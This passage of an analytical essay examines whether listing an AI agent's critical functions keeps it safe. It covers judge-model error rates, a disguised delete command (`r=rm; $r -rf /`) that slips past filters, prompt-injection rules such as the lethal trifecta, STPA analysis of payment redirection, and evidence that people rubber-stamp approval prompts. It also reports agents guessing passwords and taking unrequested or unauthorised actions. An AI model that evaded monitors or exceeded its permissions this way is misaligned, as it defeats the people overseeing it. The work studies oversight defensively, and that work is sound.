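| **GPT-6.1-Sol** | 96.9% / 96.4% | 69.2% / 66.3% | 85.4% / 84.9% |
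| **Qwen3Guard-8B, a filter for chatbots** | 71.2% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 7.0% | 98.3% / 58.3% |

The best judges are good, but their accuracy varies with the test. AgentDoG-Step gets about 1 in 50 cases wrong in its worse category on StepShield and about 1 in 8 on TS-Bench-ASB. A company whose agents do tasks unlike those in any of the three tests cannot know which error rate to expect.

Overall accuracy can also be misleading. Most steps in TS-Bench-Dojo were safe, so Qwen3Guard was right about 71.2% of all steps even though it caught no unsafe actions.

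Rare dangers cause a related problem. The published scores imply that only about 4% of the steps in StepShield were unsafe, and that roughly four in five of GPT-6.1-Sol's warnings on that test were false alarms. For AgentDoG-Step the share was a little over one in five. Suppose that in an ordinary office only one action in a thousand is unsafe. With AgentDoG-Step's error rates on StepShield, the company would get

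999 × 0.012 ≈ 12

false alarms for each unsafe action in those thousand.

These judges decide whether an action is safe in its context. Classifying functions also requires judging how severe the harm could be, which seems to be harder. Yang built a filter with 170 rules for commands and other tool calls, and tested it on 300 cases. It chose correctly between allowing, warning and blocking in 95.0% of cases, but gave the right risk level, out of five, in only 73.7%. Nearly half of the wrong levels mixed up "high" and "critical", a distinction people might also disagree about. Yang alone assigned the correct answers, so the scores measure agreement with one person.

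The filter let through 5.4% of the actions that it should have blocked. That is far better than a simple list of fifty forbidden patterns, which let through 88.4%. But if someone could make twenty independent attempts against a filter with a 5% miss rate, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better than this. An attacker can disguise a command just by writing `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which hides the name of the delete command behind a letter. On a second set of 630 cases, about 95 of them disguised, Yang's filter missed 6.4% of the dangerous actions, and 15.7% when Yang switched off the component that undoes disguises. Yang had already added rules for some cases in this set that the filter had missed, so the filter would probably do worse on new ones.

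Tatsat and Shater tried to predict the risk of a call from the model's internal activity just before it acts. Their main method, applied to OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, gave the right tier for 90.3% of 987 calls. However, 876 of those calls were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have scored 88.8%. Of the 69 high-risk calls, the method recognised 49 and rated 17 as low-risk.

A simpler version of the main method, whose reasons are harder to inspect, scored 94.0%. On a different benchmark, both versions gave the right tier only about half the time, with both GPT-OSS and a second model. In one of that benchmark's trading tasks, the main method rated looking up an order's details as high-risk, the same as placing the order. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since the researchers had to fit the new tools into their keyword scheme.

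Such software is a useful extra safeguard. But even the best judge has error rates between about 1% and 12%, so the software can't replace knowing what an agent can do.

### Closing the list by construction

The best reply to this objection is that a company can build an agent with a short list of functions. If the company doesn't give the agent a browser, for example, it doesn't have to predict everything the agent could do with one.

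The office manager's purchasing agent could have one tool that fills a basket and another that places orders of at most $200 with approved suppliers only. Someone can read the code of both tools and work out nearly everything they allow. Narrow tools already exist, and make up about 86% of those in Stein's collection. But the agent cannot buy from a supplier whose shop has no suitable tool, and this limitation is a large part of why people give agents browsers.

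Some agents do need a command line, especially those that write software. The company can limit the credentials these agents have, meaning the passwords and access tokens that other systems accept. A command line can run any program, but an ordinary program can't release a payment without a login if the bank requires one. The company can then make a finite list of the outside systems the agent can log in to and what each login allows, even though the number of programs the agent could run is unlimited.

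Listing an agent's critical functions from its credentials works only if the agent cannot get other credentials. It might find a password in a file, or guess one, as a Gemini model did in the cybersecurity test that Google disclosed. The company deploying the agent also has to restrict its internet access, because the agent can post a customer list on a public website without logging in. The approach fails if the agent uses a browser already logged in as an employee, because the agent then has all of that employee's authority.

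A supplier can add a tool to its server after the company has approved the server, and the Model Context Protocol lets a model find and call tools automatically. A closed registry prevents agents from using the added tool because they can connect only to the tools it lists, each in an approved version. A new version has to pass a review before agents can use it.

The registry's staff could check the labels too. *Tool annotations are becoming the risk vocabulary for agentic systems*, an article from the software vendor Stacklok, suggests inspecting a server's source code to confirm, for example, that a tool marked read-only never changes outside data. This makes sense for servers that a company runs itself. But a supplier that runs the server on its own machines can change the code after the inspection, and the registry may still show the old label.

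### Platforms that choose tools for each session

A registry makes the set of approved tools finite, but it does not determine which of them a given agent has. Hsu and colleagues describe how large financial companies increasingly let their staff build agents on a shared platform. The payments company Stripe has a platform that connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and its teams constantly create and change their own agents. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 employees are building agents on its platform, Eliza.

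On such platforms, the available tools can differ from one session to the next. An employee who asks about travel expenses might get an agent with access to calendars and receipts. If the same employee asks about a complaint an hour later, the agent might have access to customer records and email instead. If a platform had 1,000 tools and gave each session five of them, there would be about 8.25 trillion possible selections, too many for anyone to review in advance.

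For Hsu and colleagues, a single profile for the whole platform would be too broad to mean much. Separate profiles for each agent would miss shared faults, such as a compromised tool in the catalogue that affects every agent using it.

One proposal is a "Platform Baseline Profile" that states what no session on the platform can do. The platform's software, not just its policy, would have to block certain classes of action everywhere. The platform would also need a closed, versioned registry and a record of each session's tools and permissions that nobody can alter afterwards. A single session that exceeded the baseline profile's limits would disprove it and void the profile of every agent that relied on it.

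Limiting what any session on a platform can do makes it feasible to list critical functions that otherwise could not be listed, but this ceiling has to be high enough for the most powerful legitimate session. If one team in a bank's treasury department needs agents that release wire transfers, the bank cannot say that no session on the platform moves funds. It could move that team's agents to a separate platform and keep a lower ceiling for everyone else. If many teams need different powerful functions, the ceiling would rule out very little, and the bank would again depend on the profiles of individual agents.

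### Who could check a declared list

The company that runs an agent can most easily check the list of the agent's critical functions, but it has reasons not to check thoroughly. Hsu and colleagues note that even the teams that deploy agents do not always fully measure the agents' reach.

An outside assessor would need to see the agent's current permissions, which show what it is allowed to do, including things it has never done. The assessor would need the source code of the tools to check whether their descriptions are accurate, and a working copy of the agent, with the same tools and equivalent credentials for test accounts, to try to make it do something that is not on the list. For a platform, the assessor would also need the session records. The assessor would have to repeat these checks, since all of this can change.

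A fairly simple experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would agree on what counts as a consequential action, then ask the owners of, say, sixty deployed agents to list every such action each agent could take. Twenty of the agents would have only narrow tools, twenty a command line with restricted credentials, and twenty a browser logged in as an employee. Independent testers would then have a week with each agent to try to produce a consequential effect that its owner had not listed. They would repeat the test some months later, using the original lists.

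If the testers often succeeded against the agents with narrow tools, the critics would be right even where the case for listing functions is strongest. If they nearly always failed against those agents but succeeded against the ones with open browsers, a regulator could reasonably accept declared lists for narrow agents and treat an agent with an open browser as able to do anything its user can. Results for the agents with a command line are the hardest to predict, and they matter a lot because so many agents write software. Hsu and colleagues propose adversarial tests of this kind for platforms but have not yet reported results.

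## Whether harm comes from single functions or their combination

A company could carefully rate each function of its agent separately and still overlook a way for the agent to do serious harm. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has long argued that accidents can happen even when every part of a system does what its designers specified.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

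In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw on a wet runway in a crosswind. Reverse thrust, which slows an aircraft after landing, is dangerous in the air, so software blocked it until the aircraft was on the ground. According to slides by Thomas (2018), the software checked for a load of at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. The crosswind brought one side down first, and the wheels slid on the water instead of turning. The crew had no wheel brakes for four seconds and no reverse thrust for nine. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died.

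The software had worked as designed. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

This accident is only partial evidence against functional hazard assessment, aviation's method of rating functions. Such an assessment normally lists loss of braking on landing, so it would have included this outcome. But an engineer looking for broken parts that could lead to it would probably not have found the cause of this accident.

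The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a less serious case from the coast of Washington state. A car rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's motion triggered the device, and nobody could drive off until tow trucks arrived, even though the ferry and the device had both worked as intended.

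Leveson and Thomas say that engineers can safely analyse a system's parts separately only if the parts operate independently and behave the same way alone as they do together. There must also be no feedback loops, and engineers must be able to study any interactions two parts at a time. An LLM agent meets these conditions poorly, because almost anything it reads can affect almost anything it does afterwards.

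### The four steps of STPA

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps:

1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, then identify the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. **Control structure.** They draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. People and organisations are included.
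3. **Unsafe control actions.** They take each command in turn and ask when it would create a hazard.
4. **Causal scenarios.** They work out why someone or something might give an unsafe command, or why a safe command might not take effect.

In the third step, analysts check for four types of unsafe control action. A controller can act unsafely by failing to give a command, by giving it, by giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. The analysts also have to state the context, because whether a "brake" command is safe depends on whether the aircraft is landing or taking off.

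Nothing in the third step requires a fault. Brakes that engage perfectly during a normal take-off are still an unsafe control action.

### How one edit redirects every later payment

The invoice agent's "edit supplier record" function received fairly mild ratings, although changing a supplier's bank account number redirects later payments. An STPA can show how that would happen and what would prevent it.

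The loss to prevent is the company's money going to the wrong people. A suitable hazard is that the company is set to pay an account its supplier does not control. Leveson and Thomas invert each hazard to get a constraint, so here the company must be set to pay only accounts its suppliers control.

In the control structure, the important commands are the agent's edits to supplier records and its payment releases. The payment software takes the account number from the supplier's record. The agent receives emails and confirmation that its commands worked, while the finance staff can read its log and check the bank statement on Fridays. Nobody receives confirmation from the supplier that the account on record is correct.

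The table applies the four types to the agent's edits, alongside examples from the handbook's analysis of an airliner's automatic brakes.

| Type of unsafe control action | Automatic brakes | Edit to a supplier's bank details |
|---|---|---|
| **Not given** | The brakes do not engage on landing | The supplier has changed banks, but the agent leaves the old account on record |
| **Given** | The brakes engage during a normal take-off | The agent enters an account that the supplier does not control |
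| **Wrong time or order** | The brakes engage too late after touchdown | The agent enters the supplier's new account after releasing that day's payments |
| **Wrong duration** | The brakes release before the aircraft has slowed enough | Not applicable, because an edit has no duration |

The second row is the most worrying. The agent might misread a digit, or correctly read an email that someone else wrote in the supplier's name. Either way, the next payment is for a genuine invoice, in the right amount, within the limits and to the account on record, so checking that payment would not reveal the problem.

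The Friday check could miss the problem too. If staff compare only names and amounts, the accounts will show $4,000 paid to the supplier and the statement will show $4,000 leaving the bank. The first sign of trouble may be a complaint from the supplier. If the supplier sends one average invoice each working day and complains after 20 working days, the company will have lost

20 × $4,000 = $80,000

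from a single edit.

This analysis leads to a constraint that connects two functions. After any change to a supplier's bank details, the payment software must refuse to pay that supplier until someone has confirmed the new details with the supplier, using contact information that the agent cannot edit. If e is the time of the latest change and c is the time of the latest confirmation, the software may release a payment only when

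c > e

The condition about contact information matters because supplier records usually include a phone number. If the agent could change that number too, the clerk might call whoever had sent the false bank details.

A table that rates each function separately has no row for this constraint. A careful analyst might still notice that edits are dangerous and rate them high on Safin and Balta's scale. But the company might respond by testing the edit function more thoroughly, which would not help when the agent accurately copies a false account number. The constraint is also less disruptive than requiring approval for every payment, because it delays only payments to suppliers whose details have just changed.

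### Applications of STPA to AI systems

Most published applications of STPA to AI show that analysts can use the method and get plausible results, but they don't measure how many hazards it finds or misses.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. It has three tools, which list events, change them and send emails. In the example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the affected colleagues, revealing the reason. Reading the calendar and sending an email are both ordinary actions for this agent, and the harm comes from information passing from the calendar into the email.

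They adapted STPA to derive requirements for the agent and turned these into two precise rules. The first is that an email must not contain event details that are private from its recipient. The second is that the agent must follow every change to an event with one email to each attendee. Software outside the agent would enforce the rules by blocking some sequences of calls, requiring others, allowing safe ones automatically and asking the user about the rest.

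Doshi and colleagues tested the idea with Alloy, a program that searches a logical model for sequences of steps that violate a stated requirement. It quickly found private information leaking into emails when the rules were left out. With the rules in place, it found no violations within the limits of its search, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people.

That is a strong result about the model, but a real agent would also need correct labels on its data. If a calendar server labelled a medical appointment "public", the rule would let the agent email the details to anyone. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to intercept a real agent's calls. They limit their proposal to agents with narrow tasks because precise requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose agent.

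*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses STPA to compile a table of ways in which people could lose control of a system that contains AI. Some have little to do with a malfunction. For example, the people in charge might know they should switch the system off but hesitate because their organisation depends on it, or the AI might act faster than they can respond.

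Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents monitor chats for bomb threats. They found the table straightforward to use, and many of its entries applied. But they did not compare it with another method, and they acknowledge that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. They also left out interactions among several AI agents, which would probably produce many of the harder combinations.

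A third demonstration concerns a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a typical arrangement from public documents and analyzed it using STPA. They found, for example, that staff might correctly decide to stop the agent but do so too late because the decision procedure is slow or warnings are delayed.

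They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts list functions and record up to six things about each, including what it needs, what controls it and what it produces. The analysts then trace how the output of one function affects the others. In one pattern they found, the agent sends its code for review with an explanation. A careful reviewer who reads the explanation first may check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. A mistake can then get through even though the agent and the reviewer are both working normally.

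FRAM finds combined hazards by adding connections to a list of functions, so it is hard to use as evidence for rejecting functions altogether. However, Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed their findings with data from a real company, and they warn that other analysts could reasonably produce a different set of hazards from the same documents.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, do report measurements. They built a tool that uses language models to draft STPA analyses, then applied STPA to the tool itself. The tool has 21 rules for the analyses it writes, such as not inventing safety standards, and eight for the software around the model, such as logging every call.

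Tetteh and colleagues gave the tool 20 requests designed to provoke bad work and scored its answers from 0 to 2. With the 21 rules, the average score rose from 1.03 to 1.85, and the share of requests it handled fully safely rose from 10% to 80%. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference (1.05). Adding the eight software rules, which they credit most directly to STPA, had no significant effect either, as they had expected, because single requests do not exercise things like logging.

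They also tested whether models could derive the rules from a description of the tool. Two strong models together recovered 18 of the 21 rules and all eight of the others, while a weaker pair recovered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. They counted the rules with a keyword search, so the figures depend partly on the models' wording. In an early run, the models seemed to find more of the eight when their instructions contained more rules. This did not hold up in a repeat with fixed settings, where the weaker pair found six of the eight with no rules in its instructions and three with the full set.

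No safety engineer has independently scored the tool's output. The experiments are good evidence that specific instructions improve that output, but they did not test whether STPA finds hazards that a function-by-function table would miss.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Full hazard analysis takes time and training, so some security specialists propose simple rules against dangerous combinations. The best known comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

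- access to private data
- exposure to content that an attacker could control
- a way to send information out

A model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in an email or web page. If an agent can read such outside text, access private data, and send data out, an attacker's text could lead it to send the attacker private data. The attacker cannot steal private data this way if the agent has no access to it or no way to send it out.

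Willison argues that companies can fix such problems in their own products but cannot protect users who combine tools from different suppliers, as the Model Context Protocol encourages. A single tool can also be unsafe. GitHub's MCP server had all three capabilities by itself, since it could read public comments, access private code and publish changes.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to actions. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session:

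- **A.** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C.** It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three (A, B and C) should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval. In one of Meta's examples, a research assistant reads any website and fills in forms there (A and C), so its developers run it in a browser with no saved logins. A coding agent that works on a company's internal systems (B and C) should read only material from trusted authors.

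The invoice agent has all three properties. Anyone can email its inbox, and the agent can see supplier records, change them and send money. Meta's rule would therefore correctly require supervision. Willison's trifecta fits less well because it concerns stolen data, whereas the supplier-record hazard leads to misdirected payments.

But the Rule of Two doesn't identify which action to supervise. Having a clerk approve each payment would satisfy the rule, but the clerk would not catch a false account number if the approval screen took its numbers from the edited records. Meta warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without thinking.

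Willison raised a more basic objection in *New prompt injection papers*, a post from November 2025, where he argued that untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change things can be harmful together even without access to sensitive systems. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

The supplier-record hazard shows how that could happen. Suppose the company splits the agent's work into two sessions, so that it reads emails and updates supplier records in the morning, then makes payments in the afternoon without reading any emails. If the company doesn't class supplier records as sensitive, each session has only two of the properties. But a false account number entered in the morning is still in the records in the afternoon, so a rule that applies to one session at a time can miss the harm.

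### Treating a combination as a critical function

Supporters of function-level classification can reply that a combination of functions is itself a function. "Redirect a supplier's payments" describes an effect without naming the tools that produce it, so it is a function in the ordinary sense, and a company could list it as critical. The GGE's June 2026 text already combines functions this way, joining three of them with "and".

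This is a good reply, but it becomes laborious as the list grows, because an agent with n functions has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

| Functions | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| **5** | 10 | 10 |
| **10** | 45 | 120 |
| **40** | 780 | 9,880 |
| **1,000** | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

For an agent with ten functions, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each combination would need 7.5 hours to check the pairs and another 20 to check the triples. With forty functions, the triples alone would take more than 1,600 hours. Order can also matter, since changing a supplier's bank details can misdirect a later payment but not one already made. Counting each order separately, ten functions make 90 pairs and 720 triples.

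Software can do much of the checking if someone first decides which combinations to forbid. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, tried this on 1,520 public "skills", packages of instructions and code that users add to their agents. A program labelled each skill with any of eight capabilities it had, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and compared the labels with ten forbidden combinations. It found that 651 skills individually contained no forbidden combination, but it flagged 47,075 of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills (22.25%).

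Wang and colleagues estimated that about 18% of the program's warnings were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%), based on a sample of 200 that a person reviewed with help from two language models. The most common warning was for a skill that reads files paired with one that sends data out. Many useful agents need to do both, and only two of the 20 sampled cases of this pairing were real risks.

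The estimate implies that at most about 7% of the pairs are risky, which is still thousands of pairs that a review of single skills would miss. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) also reports tests in which individually harmless skills led to harmful outcomes when combined.

Checking a new skill against the ten combinations takes less than a millisecond, so computing time is no obstacle. But reviewing the 47,075 flagged pairs at ten minutes each would take one person almost four years of full-time work. The program also cannot find a dangerous combination that isn't on the list.

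A company with one agent could reduce the work by starting with the agent's critical functions. For each one, it would ask what information the function relies on and which other functions can change that information. Releasing a payment relies on an account number, an amount and evidence that the company ordered the goods. "Edit supplier record" can change the account number, so the company would quickly find the dangerous pair. If two of an agent's ten functions are critical, this takes at most 2 × 9 = 18 checks, compared with 45 for checking every pair.

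The company would have to repeat the question for each safeguard it adds. The clerk's phone call relies on a phone number, so the company should also check which functions can change that number. This catches a three-step hazard without searching all 120 triples. Asking the question is probably the most practical improvement to a function list, though it would not find problems like a slow decision to switch the agent off, because that delay comes from the organisation, not the agent's functions.

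### How to test what a function list misses

Evidence from other industries favours STPA. *STPA to Subsea*, Kim's slides on underwater equipment, summarises a trial of STPA by Japan's space agency on an unmanned spacecraft. STPA found everything that engineers had found with a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it. It also found design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. In another case, two people applied STPA to a US missile defence system that had already been through standard hazard analysis. In three months they found so many flaws that deployment was delayed six months while engineers fixed them.

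Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that STPA found more than the traditional methods in every comparison, at lower cost. They helped develop the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. A longer list of hazards is also not necessarily better, because some may be false alarms, as happened with the skills. The missile case is stronger evidence because someone thought the flaws were serious enough to justify a six-month delay.

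A fair test for AI agents would give three groups of analysts the same agents and equal time. One group would rate each function separately, another would also record what each critical function relies on, and the third would use STPA. Each group should include several teams working independently, because analysts differ. The newer procedure for causal scenarios in Thomas's (2025) *Developing STPA Scenarios* might reduce those differences. He reports that it is more rigorous and repeatable than the old one and often reveals unknown flaws, but that it has more steps and takes longer to teach.

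Independent testers would then try to reproduce every reported hazard on a copy of the agent, using test accounts, and count the ones they confirmed. They would also need to check hazards involving people, such as slow decisions, by running exercises with the staff who supervise the agent.

If the second group found nearly all the confirmed hazards, companies could keep their function lists and add a column for what each critical function relies on. If STPA revealed many more, especially hazards involving delays or several people, a list of functions would be a poor basis for deciding that an agent is safe. Companies could collect some of this evidence now by checking whether a control on one function would have prevented each of their past incidents, as it would have in the Replit case.

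## Whether human approval of critical functions keeps people in control

A company that marks a function as critical usually requires a person to approve it, as with IMDA's suggested checkpoints and the approval gate on the invoice agent's payments. But if the finance clerk approves whatever appears on her screen, the company's records will list its most dangerous function as the one under human control, when in practice the agent performs it alone. Nobody will then see a need for the daily limit or independent account check that an ungated function would clearly require.

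An approval gate prevents harm only if the harmful action reaches a person and that person refuses it. If a is the share of harmful actions that reach someone, and c is the share of those that the person refuses, the gate prevents this share of them:

a × c

Most published figures concern only one of the two.

### How often a person is involved

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from the public API that other companies use to build products on Claude. Claude rated each call using the developer's instructions and the conversation up to that point. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

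The 73% is an upper bound. When Anthropic checked the ratings by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it rated a call as having no person involved, but it sometimes rated a person as involved when none was, for example when a conversation contained a user's message that the agent was only moderating. Being "in the loop in some way" is also a much weaker condition than having approved the action.

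The two percentages also don't show whether people oversaw the irreversible calls. At least 27% of calls had no apparent human involvement, and the 0.8% that were irreversible could all have been among them. The study found apparent human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

The data could also understate human control. A customer's own software might hold an email until an employee approves it, and Anthropic would not see that step. Anthropic also could not reliably distinguish real actions from tests or link separate calls into one session. Viewed alone, the invoice agent's edit to a supplier's bank details would look reversible, even if it redirected the next month's payments. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can often undo mistakes.

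Newer figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so they are not directly comparable. In the February study, new users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some had probably moved from approving each step to watching the work.

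Anthropic has since changed the default to "auto mode", which replaces most approval prompts with a software filter that blocks actions it classifies as risky. By 12 November 2026, interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. The February figures therefore probably overstate how often people approve a coding agent's actions today.

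### Whether agents ask and people refuse

Agents have become fairly good at asking for approval. In tests for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025), the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the actions that called for it, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. The agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes messages.

A written policy on when to ask for approval can greatly reduce unauthorised actions by a less careful model. In deliberately difficult workplace tests reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), such a policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 6.8% to 4.3% for the newer Astra.

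People rarely refuse an agent's requests for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from early 2026, says that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August they accepted 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users weren't paying attention. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

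Developers' own accounts suggest that they approve many actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action this way. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%).

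The survey did not use a representative sample, and people may misjudge their own habits. Still, it suggests that warning staff about the dangers won't be enough to make an approval gate work.

Some approval prompts give even a careful person little to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and identifies user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user is approving whatever code the script contains.

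### An experiment with one dangerous command

Before changing Claude Code's default, Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to permission prompts. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful, and the research company recorded each tester's choice.

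Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The auto mode filter blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Filter blocked the command | Filter allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Adding a second safeguard helps much less if it misses the same things as the first. The filter missed 116 commands, and testers refused only six of those, about 5%. Putting these testers behind the filter would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

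Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after at least 50 other prompts.

Anthropic sells the product and wanted to justify the new default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than people working on their own code. A finance clerk who could lose her job over a wrong payment might do much better. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a wrong digit in an account number is harder to spot.

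Combining this result with OpenAI's lower figure for how often an agent asks gives a rough idea of where gates fail:

0.91 × 0.136 ≈ 0.12

Such a gate would stop about 12% of harmful actions. Having the agent always ask would raise that only to 13.6%, while doubling the reviewers' catch rate would raise it to about 24%. The asking and catch rates come from different products and tests, so the 12% is only an illustration, but reviewers' attention seems to be the weaker part.

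The result fits older research. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to monitor a machine that seldom fails, a job they do badly. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, and some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, those students missed it more often than students who had no aid. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. Both errors are examples of automation bias.

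### What automatic filters miss

A company could respond by replacing the human reviewer with a filter, as Anthropic largely has for coding. How well that works depends heavily on what the filter has to judge. These results are all for versions of Claude Code's auto mode from different months of 2026.

| Test | Share of risky actions missed |
|---|---|
| **52 real actions that went beyond what Anthropic's staff had asked for (early 2026)** | 17% |
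| **1,000 artificial attempts to send data out (early 2026)** | 5.7% |
| **Tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits (April)** | About four in five |
| **1,053 planted commands (published in August)** | 11% |
| **Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements (published in August)** | 7% |

The third result comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent evaluation. The researchers gave the agent tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the scope or the acceptable risk was not. Their figure is much higher partly because some actions reached the same outcome by a route that the filter did not check. They say their result does not contradict Anthropic's, because the tests involved very different work.

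Ambiguous authority is hard to judge even when the filter checks an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined among the 52 real actions, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not necessarily agreed to let it delete the history.

Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

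Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is reasonable where a mistake would do serious damage, but it leaves people responsible for exactly the actions that count as critical under a function-based scheme. The company then has to show that its reviewers do better than the testers did.

### Few approval gates or many

Supporters of function-level classification can reasonably reply that the testers had to answer a long series of mostly trivial prompts, whereas a company that has identified its critical functions can ask for approval only for those. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument by comparing two imaginary filters, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. The second may be less safe because the routine actions use up attention that the reviewer needs for the dangerous one.

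The 0.8% figure shows how much this could help. If an agent makes 10,000 calls a day and only the irreversible ones need approval, the number of approvals is

10,000 × 0.008 = 80

One person working eight hours would have six minutes for each of the 80, compared with less than three seconds for each of the 10,000. Six minutes is enough to look up an invoice and perhaps phone a supplier.

Eighty prompts is still more than 50, and testers caught only about one dangerous command in twenty after 50 prompts. Real mistakes may also be rare. If one irreversible action in 1,000 were harmful, the reviewer would approve good ones for an average of twelve or thirteen working days before seeing a harmful one.

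The 0.8% is also an average across many kinds of agent. If the invoice agent made five calls for each invoice, and one of them released the payment, the share would be 20%, and 10,000 calls would need 2,000 approvals. An agent whose main job is a critical function needs many approvals, at least if each approval covers a single action.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a small test of the argument. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on every action. A second group saw only the actions a model passed on to them. People in the third group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading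 private data.

| | Every action | Model chooses | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts per person** | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| **Unrequested actions shown, out of seven** | 7 | 7 | 5.7 |
| **Share of those that people approved** | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| **Share of all unrequested actions blocked** | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Fewer prompts did not lead to better decisions here. The group with its own rules did worst, mostly because people chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then said yes when asked. Yan sees this as reluctance to commit to a rule in advance.

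However, the sessions involved only about two minutes of decisions, which is too short for anyone to get tired, and tiredness is the main reason for having fewer gates. Some approvals may also not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people might welcome. Yan also assigned some people to the third group without randomisation, to make it larger.

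Users reject Claude Code's plans at a high rate, which is weak evidence that human approval does keep people in control. A plan appears once, before the work starts, and gives the user something substantial to judge. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection does not show that they have caught a danger. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review. The information people see when they are asked for approval may matter as much as the number of approvals required.

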